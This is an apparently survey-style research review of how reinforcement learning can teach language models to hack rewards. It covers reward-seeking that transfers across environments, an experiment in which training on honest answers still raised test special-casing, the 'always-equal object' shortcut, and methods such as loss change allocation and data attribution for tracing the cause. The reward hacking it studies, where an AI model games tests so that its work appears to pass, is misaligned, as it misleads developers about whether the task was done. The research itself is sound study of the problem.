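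More environments can change the result, because thinking about the grader may help on many tasks while a local habit helps on only one. In a simplified calculation, suppose the skill gap starts at 0.5 and closes steadily over 40 units of time. While *p*, the share of rollouts that are reward-seeking, is small, 1/*p* falls at a rate equal to the gap, for a total fall of 10. If one rollout in 1,000 is reward-seeking at first, 1/*p* drops only from 1,000 to 990, so reward-seeking barely increases. But if thinking about the grader transfers fully among *N* environments and the local skills don't transfer at all, 1/*p* falls by 10*N*. About 100 environments are then enough for reward-seeking to become common, or about 1,000 if it starts at one rollout in 10,000.

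*Physics of RL* reports simulations in which the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to dominate forms a roughly straight line against the starting probability of reward-seeking, when both are plotted on logarithmic axes. The pattern held when the environments differed and transfer between them depended on how similar they were. The absolute numbers mean little, because the simulations rescaled the environments to make the different versions comparable.

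The prediction assumes that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. If useful skills transfer better, extra environments can close the gap sooner. One commenter noted that arithmetic also generalises widely, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Another wanted the model to include a cost for learning each skill. If reward-seeking works only by drawing on local skills, improving those skills directly might work better. *Physics of RL* mentions the opposite possibility, that reward-seeking rollouts also benefit as local skills improve, which would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

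Nobody has yet tested these scaling laws on a language model. *Physics of RL* proposes building models with known skill gaps, making reward-seeking common enough to study, and training the models first on single environments and then on several together. The hypothesis that diverse training encourages reward-seeking has a clear mechanism but has not been tested directly.

### Training on honest answers

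In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether the reasoning behind an answer matters when the answer is right. They used short coding problems, each with one incorrect test case among its tests. A program could pass every test only by treating the incorrect case specially, which the researchers counted as a hack.

The researchers first gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a system prompt (an instruction placed before the task) saying that it would get no reward unless it passed the tests, even if this meant special-casing. A second language model, acting as judge, classified 28% of the answers as hacks. The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem, kept an honest one where they could, and discarded all the hacks, which left only 146 examples. They read through these and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed.

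They trained GPT-4o-mini on these honest answers in two ways. Standard training kept the hack-encouraging prompt. The other method, which they call *re-contextualisation*, removed it, so the training data paired an ordinary request with an answer the model had written while encouraged to hack. (Later work makes the opposite change to the prompt as a remedy.) They then tested both trained models on new problems of the same kind, with and without the hack-encouraging prompt.

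Standard training reduced hacking, but re-contextualised training raised it significantly above the original model's rate. This happened even though every final answer in the training data was honest. Azarbal and colleagues report that re-contextualised training produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on hacks alone. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the model trained on hacks saw them alongside an instruction to hack and could have learned only to follow that instruction. When the researchers trained on hacks and removed the instruction, hacking rose the most.

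The researchers attribute the rise to the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one trace, the model had to find the smallest of three numbers and noticed that a test expected 20 where the right answer was 0. It considered adding a special condition to satisfy the tests, then wrote the correct function. Most traces were less suspicious than this. The researchers picked ten at random and judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

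Training a model on honest answers could make it less honest, because training affects both how often the model thinks about hacking and how often it then goes through with it. Suppose a model hacks only after mentioning the tests. It mentions them in 10% of attempts and hacks in half of those, so its hack rate is 5%. If training raises the first figure to 40% and lowers the second to 30%, the hack rate rises to 12%. The same data could lower the hack rate of a model that starts out mentioning the tests in 90% of attempts and hacking in 80% of those. If training brings these figures down to 70% and 50%, its hack rate falls from 72% to 35%.

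The results from other models fit this account. The researchers trained several OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Re-contextualised training increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which already hacked at high rates. All of them hacked more after re-contextualised training than after standard training.

The researchers ran this comparison to check for *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. Such transfer tends to depend on the two models sharing the same starting network, so they took the effect on other models as evidence that the visible content of the reasoning mattered. They allow that GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest, may have learned subliminally as well. Standard training also gives a model practice at resisting prompts that urge it to hack, because it shows the model answering them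 honestly. Re-contextualised training doesn't, and this difference could explain some of the gap between the two methods for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The increases in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o are harder to explain this way, because they are increases over the models' original rates.

Filtering could also have skewed the data. One commenter suggested that the surviving examples might come mostly from problems that are hard to hack, where a model can talk about hacking but can't do it. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias, because a problem stays in the dataset if at least one answer is honest. Another commenter noted that training and testing still differ, since the researchers removed hacks from the training answers but not from the test answers.

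### Written reasoning and hidden computation

Turner called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces earlier computations. The result supports one version of that idea. A reasoning trace is part of the model's output, so training on traces that discuss passing tests makes such discussion more likely, and the model may then act on what it wrote. This follows from how the loss works, without any special theory of what happens inside the network.

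The stronger version is that training reinforces the hidden computation that produced the text. Many computations could produce the same words, and the gradient need not favour the one that did, as the two-cue policy showed. The experiment itself separated the text from the computation that produced it. GPT-4o-mini wrote about passing tests partly because a prompt told it to. The researchers removed that prompt before training, so the step of reading the instruction and acting on it could not take place during the update, and the network had to produce the same words some other way. GPT-4o is an even clearer case because it trained on text that a different network had produced.

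The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, instead of reinforcement learning. Keeping honest answers and discarding hacks is like giving rewards of 1 and 0 in REINFORCE, except that REINFORCE samples answers under the same prompt that it trains on. With the same prompt and an accurate reward, reasoning about hacks would probably become less common if it often led to a hack, because those rollouts would get no reward. It could still become more common if it also helped the model find correct solutions. Azarbal and colleagues say that re-contextualisation is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack their rewards. They worry more broadly that other kinds of training might also make models think more about hacking, and that labelling the final answers accurately might not prevent the consequences.

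The most useful missing control is training on the answers alone, without the reasoning. If hacking no longer rose, the written reasoning would be the likely cause of the original rise; if it still rose, the programs must carry some trace of the prompt. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable, as would rewriting the reasoning while keeping the same answers. They could also keep the reasoning as context but exclude its tokens from the loss, or select traces that never mention the tests. They predicted that if such selection halved the mentions of tests, the rise in hacking would shrink by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the other models. Repeated runs and longer training would show whether the rise is stable or whether continued training on honest answers eventually brings hacking back down.

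None of these controls would settle the question about hidden computation. To answer it, researchers would need networks that produce identical text through different, known circuits. They could then reward each network for that text and measure whether the circuit that produced it strengthened more than one that was active at the time but didn't help produce it.

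## Measuring each parameter's share of a training change

To test whether training strengthened one circuit more than another, researchers need to divide a change in performance among the parts of the network that training altered. *Loss change allocation* (LCA) does this for individual weights. Lan, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *LCA* (2019) to study how small image classifiers learn, and later work extended it to directions in weight space.

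### Gradient times movement

At each training step, LCA gives every weight a share of the change in loss:

share = gradient of the loss for that weight × distance the weight moved

If raising a weight would lower the loss and the optimiser raised it, the share is negative and the weight "helped". If the optimiser lowered it instead, the share is positive and the weight "hurt". The share is zero if the weight did not move or its gradient was zero. A weight's total for the run is the sum of its shares over all the steps, and a layer's share is the sum of its weights' totals.

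LCA multiplies each weight's movement by the gradient over the whole training set, but the optimiser computes that movement from a small batch of examples and momentum from earlier batches. A weight can therefore move in a direction that reduces the loss on its batch but increases the loss on the whole training set.

The shares should add up to the actual change, but they won't if the gradient changes during the step. In the policy with two cues, the score is a reward, so a positive share means the weight helped. The first step moved each weight by an amount equal to its gradient, so the shares are 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 for the intended weight and 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 for the shortcut weight. They add up to 0.3125, but the expected reward rose by only 0.277.

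LCA corrects this by also computing the gradient halfway through the step and at its end. It then averages the three gradients with weights of 1, 4 and 1 (Simpson's rule). The shortcut weight's gradient falls from 0.500 to 0.454 at the midpoint and 0.346 at the end, so its average is 0.444 and its share is 0.222. The intended weight's share becomes 0.055, and the two shares now add up to 0.277.

The correction matters much more in real networks. Without it, Lan and colleagues overestimated the total fall in loss by 75% in the mildest case and about 4,250% in the worst. When they applied it and divided steps that were still too coarse into smaller intervals, the shares added up to within 0.3% of the true change.

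The total depends only on where the weights start and finish, but each weight's share also depends on the route between those points. If the intended weight had moved all the way first, its share would have been 0.062 and the shortcut weight's 0.215. If the shortcut weight had moved first, the intended weight's share would have been 0.046 and the shortcut weight's 0.231. LCA uses the route the optimiser took, so its shares describe one training run and could differ in another run that ended at the same weights.

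### Early results from image classifiers

Lan and colleagues applied LCA to small networks that classified handwritten digits or small colour photographs. On average, only 50 to 58% of the weights with a nonzero share helped at any given step. Most weights helped about half the time, so there was no fixed group of useful ones. In ResNet-20, the average weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps. Helpful and harmful changes mostly cancelled out, and learning was the small surplus that remained, so a weight's share at a single step is not very informative.

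In ResNet-20 trained with SGD, the first and last layers raised the loss over the whole run, consistently across ten runs. Freezing the first layer at its random starting values stopped it from raising the loss, but the other layers then reduced the loss less, and the final result was no better. Freezing the last layer also made its neighbours reduce the loss less, but the network still ended with a lower loss on both training and test data.

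Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer was reacting too late. With the momentum they used, each update relied on information about nine steps old on average. When they reduced this delay in the last layer alone, its share moved steadily from hurting to helping, while the layers next to it got worse. But in some other networks all the layers helped, and changing the optimiser could change which layers hurt.

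An LCA share measures how a weight's movement changed the loss in a particular training run. Finding out what would have happened if the weight had been frozen requires another run. In the freezing experiments, for example, the first layer's share was harmful, but freezing that layer did not improve the network because the other layers then learned differently.

LCA takes a lot of computation because it needs gradients over the whole training set at every step. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) instead estimated those gradients from small random batches, which only doubled the training time of a translation model. In a check on 10,000 sentences, the estimated and exact versions ranked the parts of the model in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.905). This makes the method practical for comparing layers in larger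 models, but it doesn't establish that the shares of single weights would be as reliable.

### A second account for the intended objective

LCA divides up the change in whatever score a researcher gives it. If that score is a proxy reward, a large positive share means the weight's movement raised the proxy. A researcher who can also measure the true reward could compute a second set of shares by multiplying the same movements by the gradient of the true reward. The following calculation illustrates the idea and is not a published result.

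Suppose the two-cue policy is given a case where only the shortcut cue is present, and the true reward is 1 for doing nothing and 0 for acting. At the start of training, the gradient of this reward is −0.50 for the shortcut weight and zero for the intended weight, because its cue is absent. The training step is the same as before.

| | Moved by | Share of the proxy reward, both cues present | Share of the true reward, shortcut cue alone |
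|---|---|---|---|
| Intended weight, first-order | +0.25 | +0.0625 | 0 |
| Shortcut weight, first-order | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Intended weight, integrated | +0.25 | +0.055 | 0 |
| Shortcut weight, integrated | +0.50 | +0.222 | −0.231 |

The shortcut weight contributes the most in the first account and causes all the damage in the second. Its movement is the same in both, but the gradient has changed sign.

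The second account can also distinguish training runs that are equally good by the first. The Adam-like step moved both weights by 0.42 and reached the same proxy reward as gradient descent. When the shortcut cue appears alone, its shortcut weight lowers the true reward by 0.197, compared with 0.231 under gradient descent.

How bad the shortcut looks depends on the cases in the evaluation. If acting is right whenever both cues are present, the shortcut weight's movement does more good than harm until about 49% of the cases contain the shortcut cue alone. An evaluation with no such cases would give a second account identical to the first. Ordinary held-out data may not be enough, because it can lack these cases too. Lan and colleagues noted that comparing shares on training and validation data can identify layers that overfit, but held-out coding problems have the same flaw as the training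 problems if their tests also accept the always-equal object.

In a language model, researchers would have to estimate the second gradient from sampled answers scored by the true reward, and the estimate would be noisy. An environment like Countdown-Code, which computes both rewards exactly, would be a sensible place to try it.

### Breakthroughs hidden in the average

Averaging the loss over a whole dataset can hide how training changed it on particular examples. Suppose a model learns a hundred skills, each quite suddenly and at a different time. The loss on the examples that need a given skill drops sharply when the model learns it, but the average over all the examples looks like a smooth decline.

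*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a version of LCA for finding these drops, called projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA). POLCA computes a separate share for each example along each of a set of directions in weight space. The share is the slope of the example's loss along the direction, multiplied by how far the weights moved along it, plus a correction for curvature.

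The directions come from the *Hessian*, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. At successive checkpoints, POLCA adds the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. It then discards those along which the average loss rose over the run, since they probably reflect oscillation. Finally, it groups examples whose loss along a direction changed at similar times, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

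The share of the gain credited to each direction depends on which directions we choose. The two-cue policy's first step moved in a single direction. If we divide the gain between that direction and the one perpendicular to it, the first gets all 0.277 and the second gets nothing. The shortcut's 80% share therefore comes from dividing the gain between individual weights. Separating the examples still reveals the problem, because moving in that same direction raises the reward when both cues are present and lowers the true reward when the shortcut appears alone.

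Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a nine-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Computing each digit of the answer is a separate skill, as is carrying a 1 from the previous column. They grouped the 5,000 output digits in a validation set by how their losses changed, then measured what share of the digits in the purest group involved a carry.

| What the grouping used | Carries in the purest group | Groups with a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off |
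|---|---|---|
| Each digit's ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| LCA, one weight at a time | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

POLCA found both the digit positions and the carries, while ordinary loss curves separated only the digit positions. The comparison slightly favors POLCA, because it forms groups along many directions and so has more chances to produce a pure group, but the gap is large.

The second test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along one direction, the loss on phrases that rename a noun (as in "Paris, the capital") moved opposite to the loss on similar-looking phrases in lists, so averaging the two would partly cancel the changes.

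The researchers chose some of the labels by hand after looking at the groups, which makes the Wikipedia result less rigorous than the arithmetic one. POLCA also needs many checkpoints and a lot of computation, and a single direction may mix several skills. Both models learned by predicting text, so it is not yet known whether the method can separate a shortcut from an intended skill during reinforcement learning.

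### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

A much simpler measurement compares a model's weights before and after training and counts how many differ. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for publicly released models. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6 to 15% unchanged. The paper's broad definition of reinforcement learning included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without sampling new ones.

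The changed weights were spread through nearly all the layers, and the updates had almost full *rank*. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. In four models, the average rank of the updates was over 99% of the maximum, so they were not confined to a few directions in each matrix. An update can have full rank even if it changes very few weights. For example, an update that adds 1 to each diagonal entry of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix changes only 0.1% of the entries but has a rank of 1,000.

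Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. One run used DPO and the other used PRIME, a reinforcement learning algorithm with process rewards. On average, the new models scored 1.6 and 2.4 percentage points higher than the models from the first runs. After DPO, 94.0% of the weights were within 0.00001 of their values in the first trained model, and after PRIME, 90.5% were. In both cases, all the weights were within 0.0001.

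The match is weaker evidence than the scores that training the smaller set of weights is sufficient. The frozen weights had hardly moved in the original run, so they were bound to agree. With PRIME, only about a fifth of the weights were free to move, and nearly half of those ended up differing by more than the stricter tolerance. The looser tolerance is ten times as large, and weights that start out equal and barely move will pass it easily.

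Runs that started from the same model tended to change the same weights. When two DPO runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Overlap stayed above chance when the data and the algorithm also differed.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small number of changed weights mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, whereas DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model made almost no difference. Some of these comparisons used public checkpoints whose training settings also differed in other ways.

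### Updates too small to store

Most of these models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two or three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so a stored weight changes only if an update moves it by more than 0.00006. In reinforcement learning, Adam typically moves a weight by about 0.000001 per step, so it would take about 60 steps in the same direction to reach the next value.

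Training software usually keeps a *master copy* of the weights in a 32-bit format (fp32), where small updates can accumulate, and rounds it to the 16-bit format bf16 whenever the model computes something. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) studied five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They found that about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. The sizes of the weights and of Adam's steps were enough to predict that at least 95% would not change. They cite an earlier finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that this sparsity in the updates disappeared when training used fp32 throughout.

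This undermines Mukherjee and colleagues' 2025 description of roughly 70% of the weights in the PRIME run as untouched throughout training. Training may well have pushed on those weights at almost every step, but moved them too little or too inconsistently for the change to show up after rounding.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also criticise the counting method, arguing that a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 is unreliable because the gaps between bf16 values vary so much. A weight near 0.0005 can move by two bf16 values and still count as unchanged. They recounted on a newer set of models, using a test that detects any change in the stored number. Reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The contrast is therefore real for stored weights, although the range for reinforcement learning extends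 much lower than in the earlier count.

The two accounts differ on what causes the contrast. Miahi and Belilovsky emphasise the learning rate, which is usually smaller in reinforcement learning because large updates make it unstable. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity vanished, which supports this explanation. But they argue that rounding can't fully explain the sparsity, since the master copy lets small updates add up. Something must also keep the updates to some weights small over the whole run.

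They propose that the structure of the original model steers reinforcement learning away from the strongest patterns in each weight matrix. Five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms changed overlapping sets of weights, which formed visible stripes. In one layer, 55 to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37 to 47% expected by chance.

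Rounding could produce some of this overlap. Smaller weights have smaller gaps between stored values, so the same update is more likely to change them, and runs from the same model start with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the overlap disappeared when they rotated parts of the network without changing what it computed. That fits their explanation, but the rotation also changes which weights are small. Rounding could also account for some of the 60% overlap between seeds in the earlier study. It may have inflated the rank too, because it turns a smooth update built from a few patterns into scattered jumps, which usually take many more patterns to describe.

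*Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds most of the changes in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread fairly evenly. It also reports that separate reinforcement learning runs, unlike supervised runs, do not move along shared main directions. This finding and the overlap could both be true, since two runs can change the same weights in different directions.

### What the hidden updates do

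Many small updates can add up to a large effect. For example, suppose an output sums 10,000 active inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a weight of about 0.05. If every weight rises by 0.0001, bf16 rounding hides all the changes, but the output computed from the master copy rises by 1. If that output is a logit that starts at 0, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A single training step raised accuracy on 64 of these puzzles from 0.17 to 0.84 when the model ran in fp32, while the copy rounded to bf16 stayed at 0.19 for three steps. They estimate that the rounded copy, which writes the training answers, usually lags 50 to 150 steps behind the fp32 master copy.

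They then changed the rounding so that each weight rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make its average equal to the master value. They also computed the training loss on the same rounded copy that generated the answers. With both changes, accuracy on held-out puzzles rose from 0.12 to 0.79 in the first 20 steps, compared with 0.22 under ordinary rounding. Much of what the model was learning was therefore in updates that ordinary rounding hides. The evidence comes from one recent preprint and the single-step test is small, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that weights outside the visibly changed set don't matter.

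The retraining experiment showed that a model can reach similar scores when most of its weights are frozen. But freezing one part of a model changes what the other parts learn, as it did in the image classifiers, so the experiment can't show that the small updates did nothing in the original run.

Researchers who use LCA on such a model must also choose which copy to measure. LCA assigns a weight in the master copy a small share at every step, but in the rounded copy the weight's share is zero until it jumps to the next stored value, when LCA credits it for the whole jump. Gao and Gao found that the master copy could score 12 to 50 percentage points below the rounded copy made from it, so whether training appears to have helped might depend on the choice of copy.

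If the software keeps no higher-precision master copy of the weights, rounding permanently erases small updates. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) studied this in models that control robots. Rounding erased 79 to 99% of updates at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 96 to 99.95% at 0.00001. A weight that appears unchanged may therefore have received no gradient, or its updates may have cancelled out. Its updates may also still be accumulating in the master copy or, if there isn't one, have all been lost to rounding.

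### Where weights moved and what they do

Even an exact record of which weights changed is not enough to determine what a model learned. Suppose the two-cue policy were rewarded for doing nothing instead of acting. The first step would then move the intended weight by −0.25 and the shortcut weight by −0.50. A map of how far each weight moved would look the same as before, but the policy would have learned the opposite behaviour. Recording the directions of the changes would distinguish the two cases, and researchers have also seen update directions rotate in runs where the model learned to hack the reward. But interpreting a direction still requires knowing what the weights do.

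In the two-cue policy, each weight's role is obvious because it connects one named cue to the output. In a language model, a weight's signal passes through many later layers, which may amplify, reverse or block it. *DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to follow that signal from a column of a weight matrix, which contains all the weights through which one input acts on a layer's output. The method uses derivatives, averaged over a set of prompts, to estimate how extra activity through that column would change the logit of every possible next token.

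In tests on nine models, the estimates predicted whether a logit would rise or fall with 98% agreement. When Cui and colleagues edited the weights of 21 models to suppress or promote chosen tokens, the probabilities moved in the predicted direction. These results are much better evidence of what weights do than a record of where training changed them. One group of columns in a seven-billion-parameter model promoted "terrain", "slope" and "landscape". Other groups were hard to interpret, such as one that promoted "display", "entertainment" and "Choice".

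A column's effect on a particular answer also depends on its input. If the input is zero, the column contributes nothing, and if it is negative, the column suppresses the tokens it promotes when the input is positive. An average over prompts can therefore miss a role that appears only in unusual situations, such as when the model detects a weak test.

Researchers could apply the same method to the difference between two checkpoints and list the tokens that training had made more likely. For the sorting task, the list might include the word "class", which appears in both the shortcut and some honest solutions. To find out which behaviour the change supports, they would have to undo the change and run the model on tasks where the honest solution and the shortcut give different results.

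## Tracing a learned behaviour to training examples and internal features

When a model submits the always-equal object, a developer can look for the cause in the rollouts that training rewarded or in the network's internal features. *Data attribution* is the first approach, and it estimates how much each training example contributed to a later behaviour. The most direct test is to retrain the model without an example and check whether the behaviour changes, but a long run has far too many examples to test each one this way.

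### Influence functions and gradient products

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated the result of retraining from gradients. Let *x* measure the behaviour, and let *U*(*z*) be the training objective for a single example *z*, which is its loss with the sign reversed. If *z* counted slightly more in training, *x* would change at the rate

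∇*x* · *H*⁻¹∇*U*(*z*)

where *H* is the Hessian of the average training loss. This is an *influence function*. Removing *z* from a set of *n* examples changes *x* by about −1/*n* times this amount. The Hessian accounts for the other examples. If moving the weights in some direction would barely raise the loss on the rest of the data, those examples offer little resistance, and *z* has more influence in that direction.

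The formula assumes that the loss is strictly convex (shaped like a bowl) and that training has reached the bottom. Koh and Liang tested it on a simple handwritten-digit classifier that meets both conditions. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one misclassified digit, retrained without each in turn, and found that the loss on that digit changed almost exactly as predicted. Large neural networks don't meet these conditions. The Hessian of a seven-billion-parameter model would also have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and even methods that avoid writing it out take a lot of computation.

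Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a cheaper method called TracIn, which drops the Hessian and follows the training run instead. When plain gradient descent trains on *z* with step size η, it moves the weights by η∇*U*(*z*). By the inner-product rule, this changes *x* by about η∇*x* · ∇*U*(*z*). The example's score is the total over the run:

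TracIn(*z*) = Σ η ∇*x* · ∇*U*(*z*), summed over the steps that used *z*

An example gets a high score if the weight changes that raise its objective also strengthen the behaviour. TracIn divides a change in loss among the examples, much as LCA divides a similar change among the weights.

In a small digit classifier, the estimated change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. Garima and colleagues also mislabelled 10% of the images in a photograph dataset and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for the two rival methods. This makes TracIn useful for cleaning data, but finding bad labels is an easier test than predicting the result of retraining.

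Few developers save the weights at every step, so the practical version of TracIn adds up gradient products at a handful of checkpoints. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this can make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues found that an estimate from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the full calculation better than one from the last checkpoint, because gradients are small by the end.

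The two methods also treat repeated examples differently. If 500 rollouts all use the same trick, removing any one of them will hardly change the model, so an influence function gives each a score near zero. TracIn credits each rollout with the change it produced when the model trained on it. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the copies are influential together. But a developer who deletes only the rollout with the highest TracIn score may see no improvement.

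TracIn can also miss an example's effect on later updates. Suppose the two-cue policy trains on one prompt with both cues and another with only the intended cue, and acting earns the reward on both. The behaviour to explain is acting when only the shortcut cue is present. The second prompt has a zero gradient for the shortcut weight, so its TracIn score is zero at every step. But it strengthens the intended weight, which leaves less reward to gain on the first prompt and so slows the growth of the shortcut weight. After two updates of size 1 on both prompts, the policy acts on the shortcut alone with probability 0.832. Without the second prompt, that probability would be 0.845.

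More elaborate methods follow a training example's effect through the rest of the run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested these methods by removing an example from one update, repeating the rest of training, and comparing the actual effects with the predicted ones. For a one-billion-parameter language model trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay), predictions from a formula derived for plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 with the actual effects. A formula based on AdamW's own updates reached 0.28 to 0.67. The estimates were worst at high learning rates and for examples used early in the run, because small errors build up over the remaining steps.

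### When the model writes its own training data

These experiments used fixed datasets. But in reinforcement learning, a rollout changes the policy, which then generates the next rollouts. If an early rollout that uses the always-equal object earns a reward, later batches will contain more such rollouts, and each of those can earn a reward too.

Removing the first rollout could therefore mean either keeping all the later rollouts and repeating the updates on them, or letting the altered model write new ones. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that the result of the first experiment does not in general determine the result of the second, even if we know how the model would respond to every possible sequence of later data. In one example, the two effects have opposite signs. The second effect can be calculated from logged data in some simple settings where the model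 influences later data only through its choice of actions, with known probabilities for those actions.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by analysing one round of PPO at a time. Within a round, the policy trains on a fixed batch of its own recent experience, so TracIn applies. The method scores each record in the batch by its effect on either the probability of a chosen action or an estimate of future reward.

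One study traced how a policy in a driving simulation learned to slow down when close behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were ones in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the traffic situation. Later, the most influential records came from situations similar to tailing a car. The policy therefore seems to have learned to slow down in general before it learned when to do so.

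Hu and colleagues also found that the records most harmful to learning tended to have inaccurate advantages, often with the wrong sign. When they discarded harmful records before each update, policies matched ordinary PPO's performance in 20 to 67% fewer rounds across several games and control tasks. Discarding records at random made training worse. When Hu and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text, the filter removed about half the data and cut total running time to roughly a quarter. Toxicity also fell on new prompts when measured with a different detector, so the model had not simply learned to exploit the one used for training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies a similar filter to language models, aiming to remove rollouts whose spurious reasoning would be missed by a reward for the final answer.

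This kind of filter could do harm when the proxy is flawed. Hu and colleagues estimate future reward using the same reward as training, so a rollout that passes the tests with the always-equal object would count as helpful. The filter might also discard rollouts that slow the spread of the shortcut. To find the rollouts from which the model learned the shortcut, a developer would have to estimate each rollout's effect on the probability of the shortcut.

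Judging a rollout by a single round can also be misleading. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed the effects of individual samples over several rounds in a spacecraft-landing game. Some samples that looked harmful after one round turned out to help later. Their method, *RL-IF*, carries each sample's effect through later updates and estimates how it changes the data the policy collects.

They tested it on two simulated robots by removing groups of samples, retraining for two rounds with newly collected data, and comparing the results with the predictions. TracIn's rank correlation with the actual effects was 0.06 for one robot and 0.14 for the other, and RL-IF's was 0.19 and 0.22. Although RL-IF predicted the effects only weakly, filtering with it reduced the number of rollouts needed to match ordinary training by 43% on average. Leaving out the effect on later data made almost no difference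 to the correlations. But two rounds give that effect little time to grow, and Liu and colleagues caution that it may be larger elsewhere. It seems likely to be larger when a rare shortcut becomes common over hundreds of steps.

### A planted behaviour

A stronger test is to teach a model a behaviour from known rollouts and check whether attribution can identify those rollouts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained with GRPO. The model first learned from ten supervised examples to answer one made-up word with another. During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts received a large bonus if they contained the second word.

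Retraining confirmed that the bonus contributed to the behaviour. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the bonus was available throughout, removing the rollouts that received it lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect in any of three runs.

Gradient-based attribution mostly found the training steps at which the model was learning anything at all. About 40% of the rollouts that the methods ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9% expected by chance, but ranking steps by gradient size, with no information about the behaviour, gave almost the same result. GRPO gets no gradient from a group of answers with equal rewards, and the bonus made rewards within a group differ, so steps with many bonuses had large gradients. Among the steps at which the model was learning, no method did noticeably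 better than chance. This was partly unavoidable because Nautiyal had stored only one combined gradient per step, so all the rollouts in a step received the same score.

Nautiyal then computed separate gradients for new answers sampled from saved checkpoints. A method that works should rank an answer containing the behaviour above one without it. After Nautiyal corrected for how fluent each answer was, the main gradient method did so between 45% and 63% of the time in five tests, where guessing would give 50%. For one model, an apparently positive result disappeared when Nautiyal sampled a second set of answers, so a single successful run is poor evidence that an attribution method works.

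The gradients of individual tokens were more informative. For the tokens of the planted word, the gradient partly aligned with a target gradient taken from real answers containing the word (cosine 0.11 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect alignment). With a target that placed the word artificially at the start of a reply, the cosine was near zero or negative. The few tokens that carry a behaviour contribute little to the total gradient of a long answer, so a search for the origin of the always-equal object might do better if it used only the tokens that commit the answer to the trick, in the contexts where the model actually wrote them. The experiment supports this only for one unusual word in a small model.

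### Tracing hacking to prompts

Developers can delete a rollout only after the model has written it, but they can choose the prompts beforehand. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a simulator that predicts how reward hacking will spread among a set of prompts. For each prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else, and updates them after each simulated batch. It doesn't use the network's weights. It learns from real training runs how outcomes on one prompt affect behaviour on the others.

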